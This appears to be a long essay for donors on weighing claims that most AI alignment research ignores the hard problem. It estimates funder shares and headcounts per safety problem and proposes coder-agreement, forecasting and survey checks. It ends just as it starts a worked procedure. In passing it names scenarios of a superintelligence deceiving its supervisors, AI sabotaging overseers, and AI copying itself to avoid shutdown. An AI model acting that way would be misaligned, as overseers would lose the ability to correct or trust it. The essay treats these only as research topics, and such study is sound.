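*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each major funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving provided almost three quarters of the 2025 total.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 74% | $1,000 million | 56% |
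| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 6% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Others | $16 million | 3% | $50 million | 3% |

*Shares calculated from the estimates, leaving out two small funds. They may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

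Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is one of the more reliable, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reaches about $34 million by going through the organisations the fund supported. The forecast for Coefficient Giving is much less certain. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If that giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about a third.

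The funders also differ in what they want. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's programme on AI safety and related risks. A researcher who thinks AI companies should stop would expect Tallinn to be more receptive than the OpenAI Foundation. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving in 2025.

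### Complaints of exclusion

When one funder provides most of the money, researchers have reason to be careful about what they say. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that almost none of the people who had shaped the field could still get money from Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called. He named MIRI among many others and guessed that Redwood Research couldn't either. By his account, grantees had to avoid controversy and anything that might embarrass Moskovitz, and those who didn't take the hint would get less money without being told why. Another critic described a culture in which people felt they should check with the funder's circle before speaking or acting.

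One commenter gave a more mundane explanation, noting that Open Philanthropy had only two people making technical safety grants and suggesting that the field didn't contain many good opportunities. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, in 2022, but he didn't see this as evidence against his complaint.

The funder has accepted part of the criticism. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, its appeal to other philanthropists, says that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. It gives this as a reason for other donors to enter the field, since they can fund good work that Good Ventures does not.

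Several later grants are also evidence against a complete exclusion. Coefficient Giving now funds Redwood, and Moskovitz has given money to MIRI. Habryka himself started a grant programme in 2026, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Moskovitz, Tallinn and others. But MIRI now spends mainly on its public campaign, so Moskovitz's gift doesn't show that theorists can get money for agent foundations. Most of the complaints are about politics and reputation, and a funder could treat outspoken people unfairly while judging technical agendas well.

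The bigger problem for donors weighing dismissals is that they can't easily tell who is keeping quiet. Some researchers at organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving may privately think most of the work it funds is useless, but saying so would be risky. MIRI, by contrast, had millions of dollars in reserve when Soares published his survey. Public dismissals may therefore come disproportionately from people with independent money or no hope of a grant, and everyone else's silence is only weak evidence that the mainstream work is good.

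### Money from AI companies

There will soon be more donors, many of them rich from building AI. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard. Many of its 5,300 employees will also have large sums to give, and the company adds shares of its own when they donate theirs. Most of the employees' shares are locked up until spring 2027.

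Nobody knows how much of this will reach alignment research. The $40 billion a year that Stan reported is Berger's projection of what AI wealth will add to all American philanthropy, including global health. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a new fund that it will wholly own. It gives the example of using the fund to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, while its AI safety research stays inside the company. Still, if the founders spent 1% of their pledge on outside alignment research, that would be $1.1 billion, more than the bulletin's forecast for Coefficient Giving in 2026.

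The new donors could weaken Coefficient Giving's hold on the field, and some of them will know enough to judge technical work themselves. But people who made their money at an AI company may find it hard to believe that the alignment methods it uses are worthless, so a small camp that says this may not gain sympathetic donors even though there are more potential donors. The pledge involves two of the judges from 2016, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, whom KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* names among Anthropic's co-founders.

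## Counting the work independently

Donors who trust neither the camps nor the largest funder can still check part of a dismissal claim for themselves. "Almost nobody works on the hard problem" sounds like a single statement, but anyone who accepts it has to accept four:

- The problem the speaker names is real, and alignment fails if nobody solves it.
- Most existing agendas don't aim at that problem.
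- Those agendas wouldn't help with it even if they succeeded.
- Few people work on the agendas that are left.

Outsiders can count the people working on the remaining agendas. They can also judge what an agenda aims at, if someone has described the problem clearly enough that two strangers would apply the description the same way. The other two statements need technical argument, because a survey of the field can't show that the sharp left turn will happen, or that a perfect lie detector would be useless if it did.

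Counting is much better at refuting a dismissal claim than at confirming one. Suppose a donor gives the four statements probabilities of 50%, 80%, 70% and 90%, in the order above, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%. If a survey made the donor certain about the aims and the headcount, that probability would rise only to 35%. If the survey instead found hundreds of people working on the remaining agendas, the probability would fall almost to zero.

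### Tagging agendas with problems

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has enough detail to try this. Arb, a small research consultancy, collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025. It kept about 800 and sorted them into 74 entries, each describing an agenda or part of one. The reviewers tagged most entries with their best guess about which of 13 problems the work would affect if it succeeded. This is close to the test Soares used in his survey of research plans. But a tag mixes two of the four statements, because an agenda could help with a problem without aiming at it.

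The 13 problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), which David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wrote to explain how his own programme would deal with each one. In that programme, an AI would have to prove that its plan met a formal safety requirement before anyone acted on the plan. Arb calls the problems "noncanonical" in *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, and notes that each reflects one particular view of the field.

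The most common tag, with 29 agendas, is wrong generalisation, in which an AI learns a goal in training and then behaves in unintended ways in new situations. Twenty-six agendas, many of them among those 29, have the tag for a superintelligence that deceives its human supervisors. Only six have the tag for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and none has the tag for plans too complex for people to understand.

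That zero may come from the tagging rather than a gap in the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had left out the same problem because the reviewers considered it largely beyond their scope. In his list, davidad also proposes that people check the safety requirement, which should be much simpler than the plan, and leave a computer to check that the plan meets it. Arb includes this kind of work as "Guaranteed-Safe AI" and gives it five other tags, although it is an obvious candidate for this one.

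The list can also leave out what its author considers hardest. Replying to a comment, davidad said he would be delighted if others concluded that "the hard part" of AI safety might be building a framework in which scientific models at different levels of detail fit together. Building that framework isn't one of the 13 problems, so counting the tags can't show how many people work on it.

### Counting people instead of agendas

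Soares's claim was about person-hours, and an agenda can occupy one person or several hundred. Arb estimates the number of full-time workers for most entries, usually as a range such as 1–10 or 50–100. Adding up the lower and upper ends of these ranges separately gives a low and a high total for each problem.

| Problem | Agendas | Workers, low | Workers, high | Agendas with no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
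| Goals that generalise wrongly | 29 | 577 | 1,367 | 1 |
| Deceived human supervisors | 26 | 605 | 1,505 | 1 |
| Values that are hard to specify | 24 | 335 | 953 | 5 |
| Hacked software supervisors | 13 | 136 | 485 | 0 |
| Escape from confinement | 8 | 291 | 580 | 0 |
| Instrumental convergence | 8 | 29 | 85 | 0 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 13 | 45 | 1 |
| Plans too complex to understand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
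| *All 74 entries* | 74 | 1,642 | 3,372 | 10 |

*Totals calculated from Arb's bands, counting "100+" as 100 and ">500" as 500, so the high totals could be too low. One estimate of over 500 covers six entries, five of which are among the ten without an estimate of their own. Agendas with several tags appear in several rows.*

Counting people instead of agendas makes the most difference for corrigibility. It has about a fifth as many agendas as wrong generalisation, but between a thirtieth and a forty-fourth as many workers. Instrumental convergence and escape from confinement have eight agendas each, but seven to ten times as many people work on escape, because that category includes large efforts to attack current models and to block misuse.

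Theory shows the same pattern, with nine of the 74 entries (12%) but only 14 to 73 workers, or one to two per cent of the total. The worker count excludes agent foundations, for which Arb gives no estimate. On theory, at least, the recount supports Soares's impression that few people are working on it.

A single tag can change a small total a lot, though. Guaranteed-Safe AI doesn't have the corrigibility tag either, although davidad proposes to solve that problem too, with a timer that shuts the system down at regular intervals so that people can change course. Adding the tag raises the corrigibility total from 13–45 workers to 23–145. Without the tag, one more corrigibility researcher would look 75 to 126 times as valuable as a headcount suggests to a donor who gives everyone else's work a weight of zero. With the tag, the multiple would be 23 to 71.

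The grand total is probably too high. Even the low figure of 1,642 is well above the roughly 1,000 people 80,000 Hours counts. Many researchers work on several agendas, and Arb includes a large group whom others might not count as safety researchers.

### The largest area has no tag

That group works on what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, the routine work of training and adjusting current models until their outputs are acceptable. Arb estimates that more than 500 people do this "in some sense" and gives the work no problem tags. In the 2024 edition, the reviewers estimated over 1,000 people and said the tags were missing because this work is an implicit challenge to the whole framing. The two estimates are compatible, since 1,200 people would also be more than 500, but they show how loose the bands are.

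The share of the field working on wrong generalisation is 35–41% if these 500 people aren't counted as working on it, and 55–66% if they are. No other coding decision changes the result as much, and the camps would disagree about it. Soares thinks training on human feedback assumes the hard problem away. People who expect that training to work would say they deal with wrong generalisation every day by finding and correcting cases where a model misbehaves.

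Counting agendas doesn't avoid the difficulty. The review's website divides iterative alignment into six entries under *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*. Tagging all six with wrong generalisation would raise the count for that problem from 29 to 35, but counting them as one agenda would raise it only to 30. The number of workers at least doesn't depend on how finely the reviewers divide an area.

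Some of the other missing tags look like oversights. Detectors that catch a model lying have no tag, though Arb's description suggests using them to supervise training. The same goes for control, getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage its overseers. Counting both under deceived supervisors would raise that total only to 620–1,605.

A narrower definition of the problem gives a lower count. Soares was worried about systems that become far more capable than today's, whereas the tag for wrong generalisation also covers odd behaviour in current models. Arb labelled some agendas by the level of difficulty they are meant for, using a scale from Richard Ngo that runs up to a "worst case" in which AI systems seek power and deceive people from the start. Only six of the 29 agendas have the "worst case" label, and they employ 132–400 people. Of these, 100–200 try to reverse-engineer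 neural networks, which Soares approved of but wanted done far more ambitiously. Fifteen of the 29 agendas have no difficulty label, so the true number may be higher.

The same data can support a figure of 132 workers or 1,867, depending on how someone words the problem and classifies routine alignment work. A donor who hears that "almost nobody" works on a problem should ask how it is defined before asking how many people work on it.

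### When somebody checks the tags

The 2024 edition used the same 13 problems, which allows a rough test of consistency. Nine agendas are recognisable in both editions and have tags in each. Five have the same tags both times, and the other four gained the tag for wrong generalisation in 2025. Researchers working on one of these four, causal abstraction, try to show that a neural network carries out a simpler procedure that people can understand. The agenda lost both of its 2024 tags, hard-to-specify values and deceived supervisors, so its tags in the two editions don't overlap.

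The reviewers probably began to read that tag more broadly, because it would be a coincidence if all four agendas had moved towards the same problem within a year. Without the four additions, wrong generalisation would have 25 agendas and 414–1,034 workers. The five agendas that kept their tags aren't strong evidence that the tagging is reliable, because the reviewers started from the previous year's list and may have carried the tags over.

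Researchers sometimes disagree with the tags on their own work. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, corrected his entry in the comments on the 2024 edition. The reviewers had tagged it with the problem that people couldn't bargain with a superintelligence as equals over values. Altair said he wouldn't use that tag. He explained that his group was mostly trying to understand the listed problems better so that other people could solve, postpone or avoid them, rather than solving them itself. He also moved the work from the worst-case label to a milder one and said it had averaged two staff that year, and the reviewers changed the entry.

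A year later, they merged Altair's group into a broader entry on agent foundations and gave it three tags, including corrigibility. Five of the eight researchers named there had been in Altair's 2024 entry. By his account, most of the people listed under one of the six agendas that count towards corrigibility aren't trying to solve it directly. Their work could still be useful, since understanding a problem usually comes before solving it, so a coder who classifies agendas by their aims would tag this one differently from a coder who goes by what it might eventually help with.

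Altair claimed less for his work than the reviewers had, and so did others. A group that studies game theory for AI had two tags, but submitted its own criticism that its plan was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". A researcher on collective intelligence claimed more, saying the work was meant for every level of difficulty, not only the optimistic case the reviewers had recorded. Insiders know what they intend, so a good survey should ask them, but it should publish their answers next to the coders' rather than replace either.

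### What the review can't see

Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in almost any of the areas. They asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise, and they thank people from several camps, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. A commenter from the company AE Studio still found three of its papers listed under invented titles, along with a critique that didn't exist, and suspected that a language model had made them up. The reviewers, who had used language models for simple tasks, corrected the entry when they heard. Doubtful tags may go unnoticed more easily than wrong titles, which a paper's author can readily spot.

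Relying on public work creates a more serious bias. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", such as problems people can already write papers about. Wentworth accuses the field of doing too much of almost exactly this kind of work. A survey that mainly finds such work would make his accusation look true even if many people were struggling with harder problems in private. In the review's *Methodology*, the reviewers warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is only weak evidence about whether the work is relevant. The review also misses private research inside AI companies, which could easily involve more people than the 13–45 counted for corrigibility.

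The tags also don't show how likely an agenda is to succeed, or whether it might do harm. One reader of the 2025 edition thought that control research was making disaster more likely by preventing small failures that would serve as warnings. The introduction to the 2024 edition cautions that activity isn't progress, and mentions someone who opposed publishing the review because its length would make people think the field had achieved a lot.

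Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 edition and has its own interest in how this research looks. Arb discloses the funding and has published its data and code, so a reader who suspects the funding influenced the tags can change them and recalculate the totals.

### A count that both camps could accept

Other maps of the field don't solve these problems. The postdoctoral researcher who wrote *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) warns that it probably favours the areas he knows best, which is likely true of anyone who maps a field alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has many contributors and organises research by task, such as assessing the risk of losing control of an AI. A list of priorities shows what its contributors want done, but a donor estimating neglectedness needs to know who is already doing it. Arb has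 considered updating its review continuously instead of annually. That would help in a field it believes is growing by about 20% a year, though it wouldn't make the tags more reliable.

Using more coders would make the count more independent. Before coding began, each camp could describe its hard problem in a paragraph, with a few examples of work that counts and work that doesn't, so that it couldn't adjust the definition to suit the result. An editor would then write a short, plain description of every agenda, leaving out the names of researchers, organisations and funders. Nine coders might read them all: three theorists, three people who experiment on current models and three machine-learning researchers from outside the field. For each problem, they would say separately whether the agenda aims at it and whether success would help solve it. At 20 minutes per agenda, 74 agendas would take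 each coder about 25 hours.

The coders wouldn't be completely blind, because anyone who knows the field would recognise natural abstractions without Wentworth's name attached. They could record which camp they thought each agenda came from. The organisers could then check whether coders were more generous to work they believed came from their own camp, and whether they agreed more about agendas from neither camp.

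The organisers should also publish a score for how well the coders agreed. A simple percentage would be misleading, because most agendas don't address most problems and coders will agree on a long list of easy noes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each find six agendas out of 74 that aim at corrigibility, but have only three in common. They agree on 68 of the 74, or 92%, but two people who each picked six agendas at random would agree on about 85%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.92 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.46. The coders agree on only three of the nine agendas that either of them picked. Related measures work for more than two coders.

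If theorists and experimenters agreed on what the agendas aim at, a donor could rely on the count whichever camp was right about the hard problem. The camps might still disagree about which agendas would help, but the donor would then know which technical arguments to ask about. Low agreement even among coders from the same camp would undermine that camp's claims about how few people work on its problem, because its own members couldn't reliably recognise such work.

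To measure hours, which coding agendas wouldn't do, the organisers could ask a random sample of researchers how they had divided their working time over the past month. Each person's time adds up to 100%, so the survey would count nobody twice, and people could report private work without describing it. If 5% of a sample of 200 worked full time on a problem and the rest didn't work on it, the true share of researchers' time would probably lie between 2% and 8%. That is precise enough to test a claim that almost nobody works on the problem, though the organisers would first have to decide whether to include the 500 or more people doing routine alignment.

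## Testing the judges

Even with a reliable count of agendas, donors must rely on someone's technical judgement about whether a camp's hard problem is real and whether rival work would help with it. Donors who can't assess that judgement themselves can still check how carefully the person making it has treated both sides.

The checks don't need to establish a motive. Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, distinguish allegiance that might explain a result from allegiance that researchers have shown to cause it. If a judge does badly on a check, donors have reason to trust the verdict less, whether the cause is loyalty, self-interest or haste.

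### One standard for both sides

Anyone who calls rival work worthless has some test in mind that the work fails. A donor can ask the critic to write down that test and apply it just as strictly to the critic's own agenda.

Psychologists have some evidence that this kind of exercise helps. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people with strong opinions on the death penalty evaluated studies of it. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but they became less biased when they asked themselves whether they would have accepted the same methods if the result had gone the other way.

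Soares has already done part of this by applying his test to the work MIRI supports as well as to everyone else's. That test suits theorists because it leaves out their chance of success. MIRI's theoretical work would do badly on Aschenbrenner's test, which requires a plan that could work within five years. Each man's favourite kind of work does well on his own test, so a donor should apply both tests to both kinds.

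The exercise often shows that an objection applies to every camp. Suppose a theorist objects that a method for monitoring AI relies on an untested assumption about superhuman systems. If her theorems rely on one too, the objection lowers the quality weight of both agendas. It may leave the ratio of the weights unchanged, and only that ratio affects how neglected her camp looks.

A critic can game this check by choosing the test after seeing who would pass, or by marking her own work generously. A vague test, such as whether research "engages with the core difficulty", makes both easy. Letting a rival choose a second test helps, as does having someone from neither camp do the marking.

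### Describing the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011 for political arguments. A critic writes the case for a position she rejects, and supporters of that position try to tell her essay from essays by their own side. If they can't, she probably understands what she is rejecting. In AI safety, a theorist might explain why training on human feedback could keep working in more capable systems, and an experimenter might explain how theorems about idealised agents could matter for real ones. Soares, who warned that he was probably misdescribing some of his rivals, might have caught several mistakes this way before publishing.

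In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the researchers found that the lists matched well. The two sides still disagreed, so misunderstanding can't have been the main cause of the dispute.

But the researchers judged the match themselves. A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried side's list left out its first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right. People who hold a position are likely to notice when its leading argument is missing, which is why Caplan's version of the test uses them as judges.

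A small camp can't provide many judges, though. Suppose 20 supporters each see one pair of essays and guess which one the critic wrote. At least 15 have to guess right for luck to be an unlikely explanation. If supporters can really spot the critic 70% of the time, they will reach 15 in only about 42% of tests, so she will usually pass when she should fail. If she writes five short essays on different points and each supporter judges five pairs, she should fail about 99% of the time, provided the guesses are independent.

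A critic could also pass by copying a camp's vocabulary or having a language model write the essay. A typed conversation, in which supporters ask follow-up questions without knowing who is answering, is harder to fake. Supporters could cheat too, by including a private signal in the genuine essays. Even an honest pass shows only that the critic understands the case for the agenda, and she may still be wrong to reject it.

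### Proposals without names

Removing names and affiliations from proposals should stop judges from rewarding their friends or deferring to famous institutions. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference in 2017. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names. The reviewers who saw the names favoured papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities and companies.

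In alignment, a proposal's style will often reveal its author. The field is small, and many of its theorists developed their vocabulary together on the same forums. Some agendas are so closely tied to one person that a single technical term identifies that person. An editor could rewrite every proposal in plain language, but this might remove the precision that distinguishes a good proposal from a bad one.

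An editor also can't hide from reviewers whether a proposal is for theorems or experiments, which is what the camps disagree about. In Boudreau's medical experiment, reviewers who didn't know the applicants' names still scored proposals differently depending on how close the subject was to their own work.

Blind assessment may be more useful for testing a judge's knowledge of one agenda than for comparing camps. A donor could give a theorist who dismisses interpretability twenty old proposals from that field with the names removed. Ten led to methods that interpretability researchers still use, and the other ten produced nothing useful. If she generally marks the successful ones higher, she knows something about the work she dismisses. If she gives all twenty the lowest mark, the donor will have little idea whether she saw a flaw they all share or didn't look closely.

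Jha and colleagues recommend separate pools of reviewers for research with different alignment goals, because a paper can advance one goal and harm another. Such reviewers would probably be better at picking the best work within an agenda. But a camp with its own reviewers would rarely hear from anyone who doubts its whole agenda, and donors choosing between camps need to hear those doubts.

Judges can get around blinding by working out who wrote a proposal and not admitting it. Organisers can ask judges to guess the author after marking each proposal, then look at the marks given when the guess was wrong. A judge who gives higher marks to proposals she wrongly attributes to her own camp is rewarding the supposed author, though she may honestly expect better work from people she knows.

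### Agreeing in advance on what would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on what the possible results would mean. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) presents this as a way to deal with scientific disputes that otherwise stay unresolved. In one large example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, of how political ideology relates to people's willingness to change their beliefs in response to evidence. The collaborators registered their plans in advance, which made it harder for either side to choose a favourable analysis later.

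Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration about AI risk with eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others with specialist knowledge. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the worried participants.

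Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030.

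At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Much of this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI.

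Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by how much each answer would teach a participant. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the question. The value of the question is

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] measures how far a belief moves when it changes from q to p. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her 20% would rise to 28% if AI did this and fall to about 16% if it didn't. On average, the answer would give her only 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. That still made it a fairly good question by the study's standards.

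| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the worried side agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
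| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

*Medians for each group. The researchers calculated the "if not" estimates from participants' other answers.*

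The five alignment researchers in the first row include Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah. If three of the five changed their minds, it would greatly reassure the worried group but have no effect on the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to follow their friends. Either way, an endorsement from a camp's own experts may do little to persuade people outside it.

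The crux about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would bring the two sides closest together, but its answer should close about 5% of the gap for the median pair. The study found that much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

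The researchers mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason for the lack of convergence. One reader argued that the worried group had more to gain from its opinion, because its members would be some of the most important people in history if they were right. The superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. But the discussions produced hardly any new evidence about AI, so people who started with very different beliefs had little reason to converge, whatever their motives.

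Another reader asked whether the worried group trusted long theoretical arguments in general or only those about AI. The reader would suspect special pleading if the group trusted only those about AI. This question again tests whether people apply a single standard, and it would be a good one to ask theorists who dismiss experiments.

To test a claim that an agenda is worthless, a few theorists and experimenters could each say what quality weight they would give it after each of several possible results. They might choose only results they expect to support their view, or events so extreme that they will almost certainly never have to change their minds. It also matters who chooses the judges. In the study's question about a theoretical solution, the worried side chose the experts.

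People are also poor at predicting how they will react. After thinking for ten minutes, the median worried participant said that a series of worsening disasters caused by AI would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, the median participant said 17%, which was lower than their original estimate. Donors should record what people say would change their minds, but shouldn't treat it as a firm commitment.

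### Predictions that have come due

Most of the study's questions run until 2030, including one on whether AI will by then forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters. The worried group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems are already about level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

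All eleven sceptics had also taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since had answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists 8.6%, before it did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

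Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. A camp that predicts the next three years well has therefore shown some skill, but has given donors little reason to trust its views on superhuman AI.

Dated predictions can still help test a camp's claims about other people's work. The camp lists results that its own and rival agendas might achieve by a set date, gives each a probability, and names someone to decide which ones were achieved. Rivals forecast the same results. MIRI took a step in this direction when it predicted what reviewers would think of its papers, although it was forecasting opinions of the work rather than later results.

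The choice of scoring rule affects how heavily a camp is penalised for dismissing its rivals too confidently. Suppose rivals hope to reach twenty milestones within a year, a camp gives them no chance of reaching any, and they reach two. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the milestone is reached and 0 if not, so lower is better. The camp scores 0.10, barely worse than the 0.09 scored by someone who gave every milestone a 10% chance. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the camp's penalty is infinite. A camp that really believes its rivals have no chance should accept the logarithmic rule.

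Pessimists have an advantage because most research produces little in any one year. In the 2022 tournament, always predicting no change beat the individual forecasters. Donors should compare a camp's score with the score for predicting no change before crediting the camp with insight. A camp can also predict that its rivals will reach every milestone but insist that none of the milestones matters. Its forecasts then can't test whether it is right to dismiss the rivals' work.

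### Asking researchers to divide a budget

Surveys can show whether a dismissal is one camp's opinion or a common view. Donors would learn the most from asking researchers in every camp how they would divide a fixed sum among the agendas.

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked a similar question. They published answers from the 59 people who agreed to share them, but gave no response rate. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer on resources was −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents could also name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research was chosen by 15% and came tenth out of 14.

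These respondents may think technical research already has enough money without thinking it is worthless. One critic pointed out that the question didn't make clear whether the total budget was fixed. He also complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views, promoted memos on some of the topics, and then published the answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

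*Expert Survey*, a study of priorities in AI safety and security, asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. Some of the most promising areas involved early warning and monitoring of AI risks. Separate ratings help because an important area can look neglected when nobody can make progress on it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, surveying more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to a variety of issues. But Field's survey showed that many people in the wider profession know little about alignment, and only about 10% of those Field contacted took part.

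Another approach is to ask people what trade-offs they would make. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reported that respondents valued a 5% improvement in American AI policy about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker or 13 technical AI academics, which implies a value of about $620,000 per academic. One commenter, who admitted being biased, found the low value placed on policy extremely implausible. Explicit trade-offs at least give critics a number to dispute, unlike claims such as "almost nobody is working on this."

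If the survey affects how money is divided, researchers have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 20 theorists and 80 other researchers divide a budget. The theorists honestly want 30% for theory and the others want 10%, so the average is 14%. If the theorists all say 100%, the average doubles to 28%, but the median stays at 10%. The median protects against this exaggeration, but it also lets a large camp outvote a small one that may be right. A donor should look at each camp's answers separately, and especially at how much researchers would give to agendas other than their own.

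### When early results may not count

A camp can object that none of these results matters because they don't show whether a method will keep working in systems far more capable than people, which nobody can observe in time. Bowkis and colleagues explain why this objection has merit. A real test of such a system could be disastrous, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or studies of weaker models, and they can badly misjudge how much the results reveal about the system they care about.

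Passing a test can be weak evidence that a method will work. As an invented example, suppose a method has a 20% chance of working in superhuman systems. It has a 95% chance of passing a test on today's models if it would work in superhuman systems, and a 70% chance if it wouldn't. A pass raises the probability that it works only to about 25%. Ten independent passes would raise it to about 84%, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that research results often share assumptions and methods. If all ten tests would miss the same flaw, the donor may learn little more from them than from one.

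The donor learns more from a failure, which lowers the probability from 20% to 4%. A theorist can reasonably take failures in current models more seriously than successes. But she can't say the tests are irrelevant and also cite the failures as support. If she thinks a method that will eventually work is no more likely to pass the tests than one that won't, neither outcome should affect her opinion.

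Most agendas do imply something researchers can look for sooner. If natural abstractions exist, networks trained separately on different data should often learn the same concepts. Interpretability researchers should be able to find a hidden goal that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model. If debate between AIs helps people supervise them, judges should reach better answers as the debaters become more capable. Agent foundations researchers should be able to relax some of their idealised assumptions and explain behaviour that other methods miss in real systems.

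Such results wouldn't prove that an agenda solves the hard problem, but repeated failures to get them should lower its weight. A camp could answer that its agenda implies no results before superhuman AI arrives. Its case for giving its own work more weight than its rivals' would then rest entirely on arguments. Those arguments may be good, and outsiders can examine them, but the donor should expect the same arguments to be available in ten years whether or not the agenda is making progress.

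### What to do with a funding appeal

Suppose a camp of 20 asks a donor for $1 million, saying that almost none of the work by the other 980 researchers in the field addresses the hard problem. The donor could proceed as follows:

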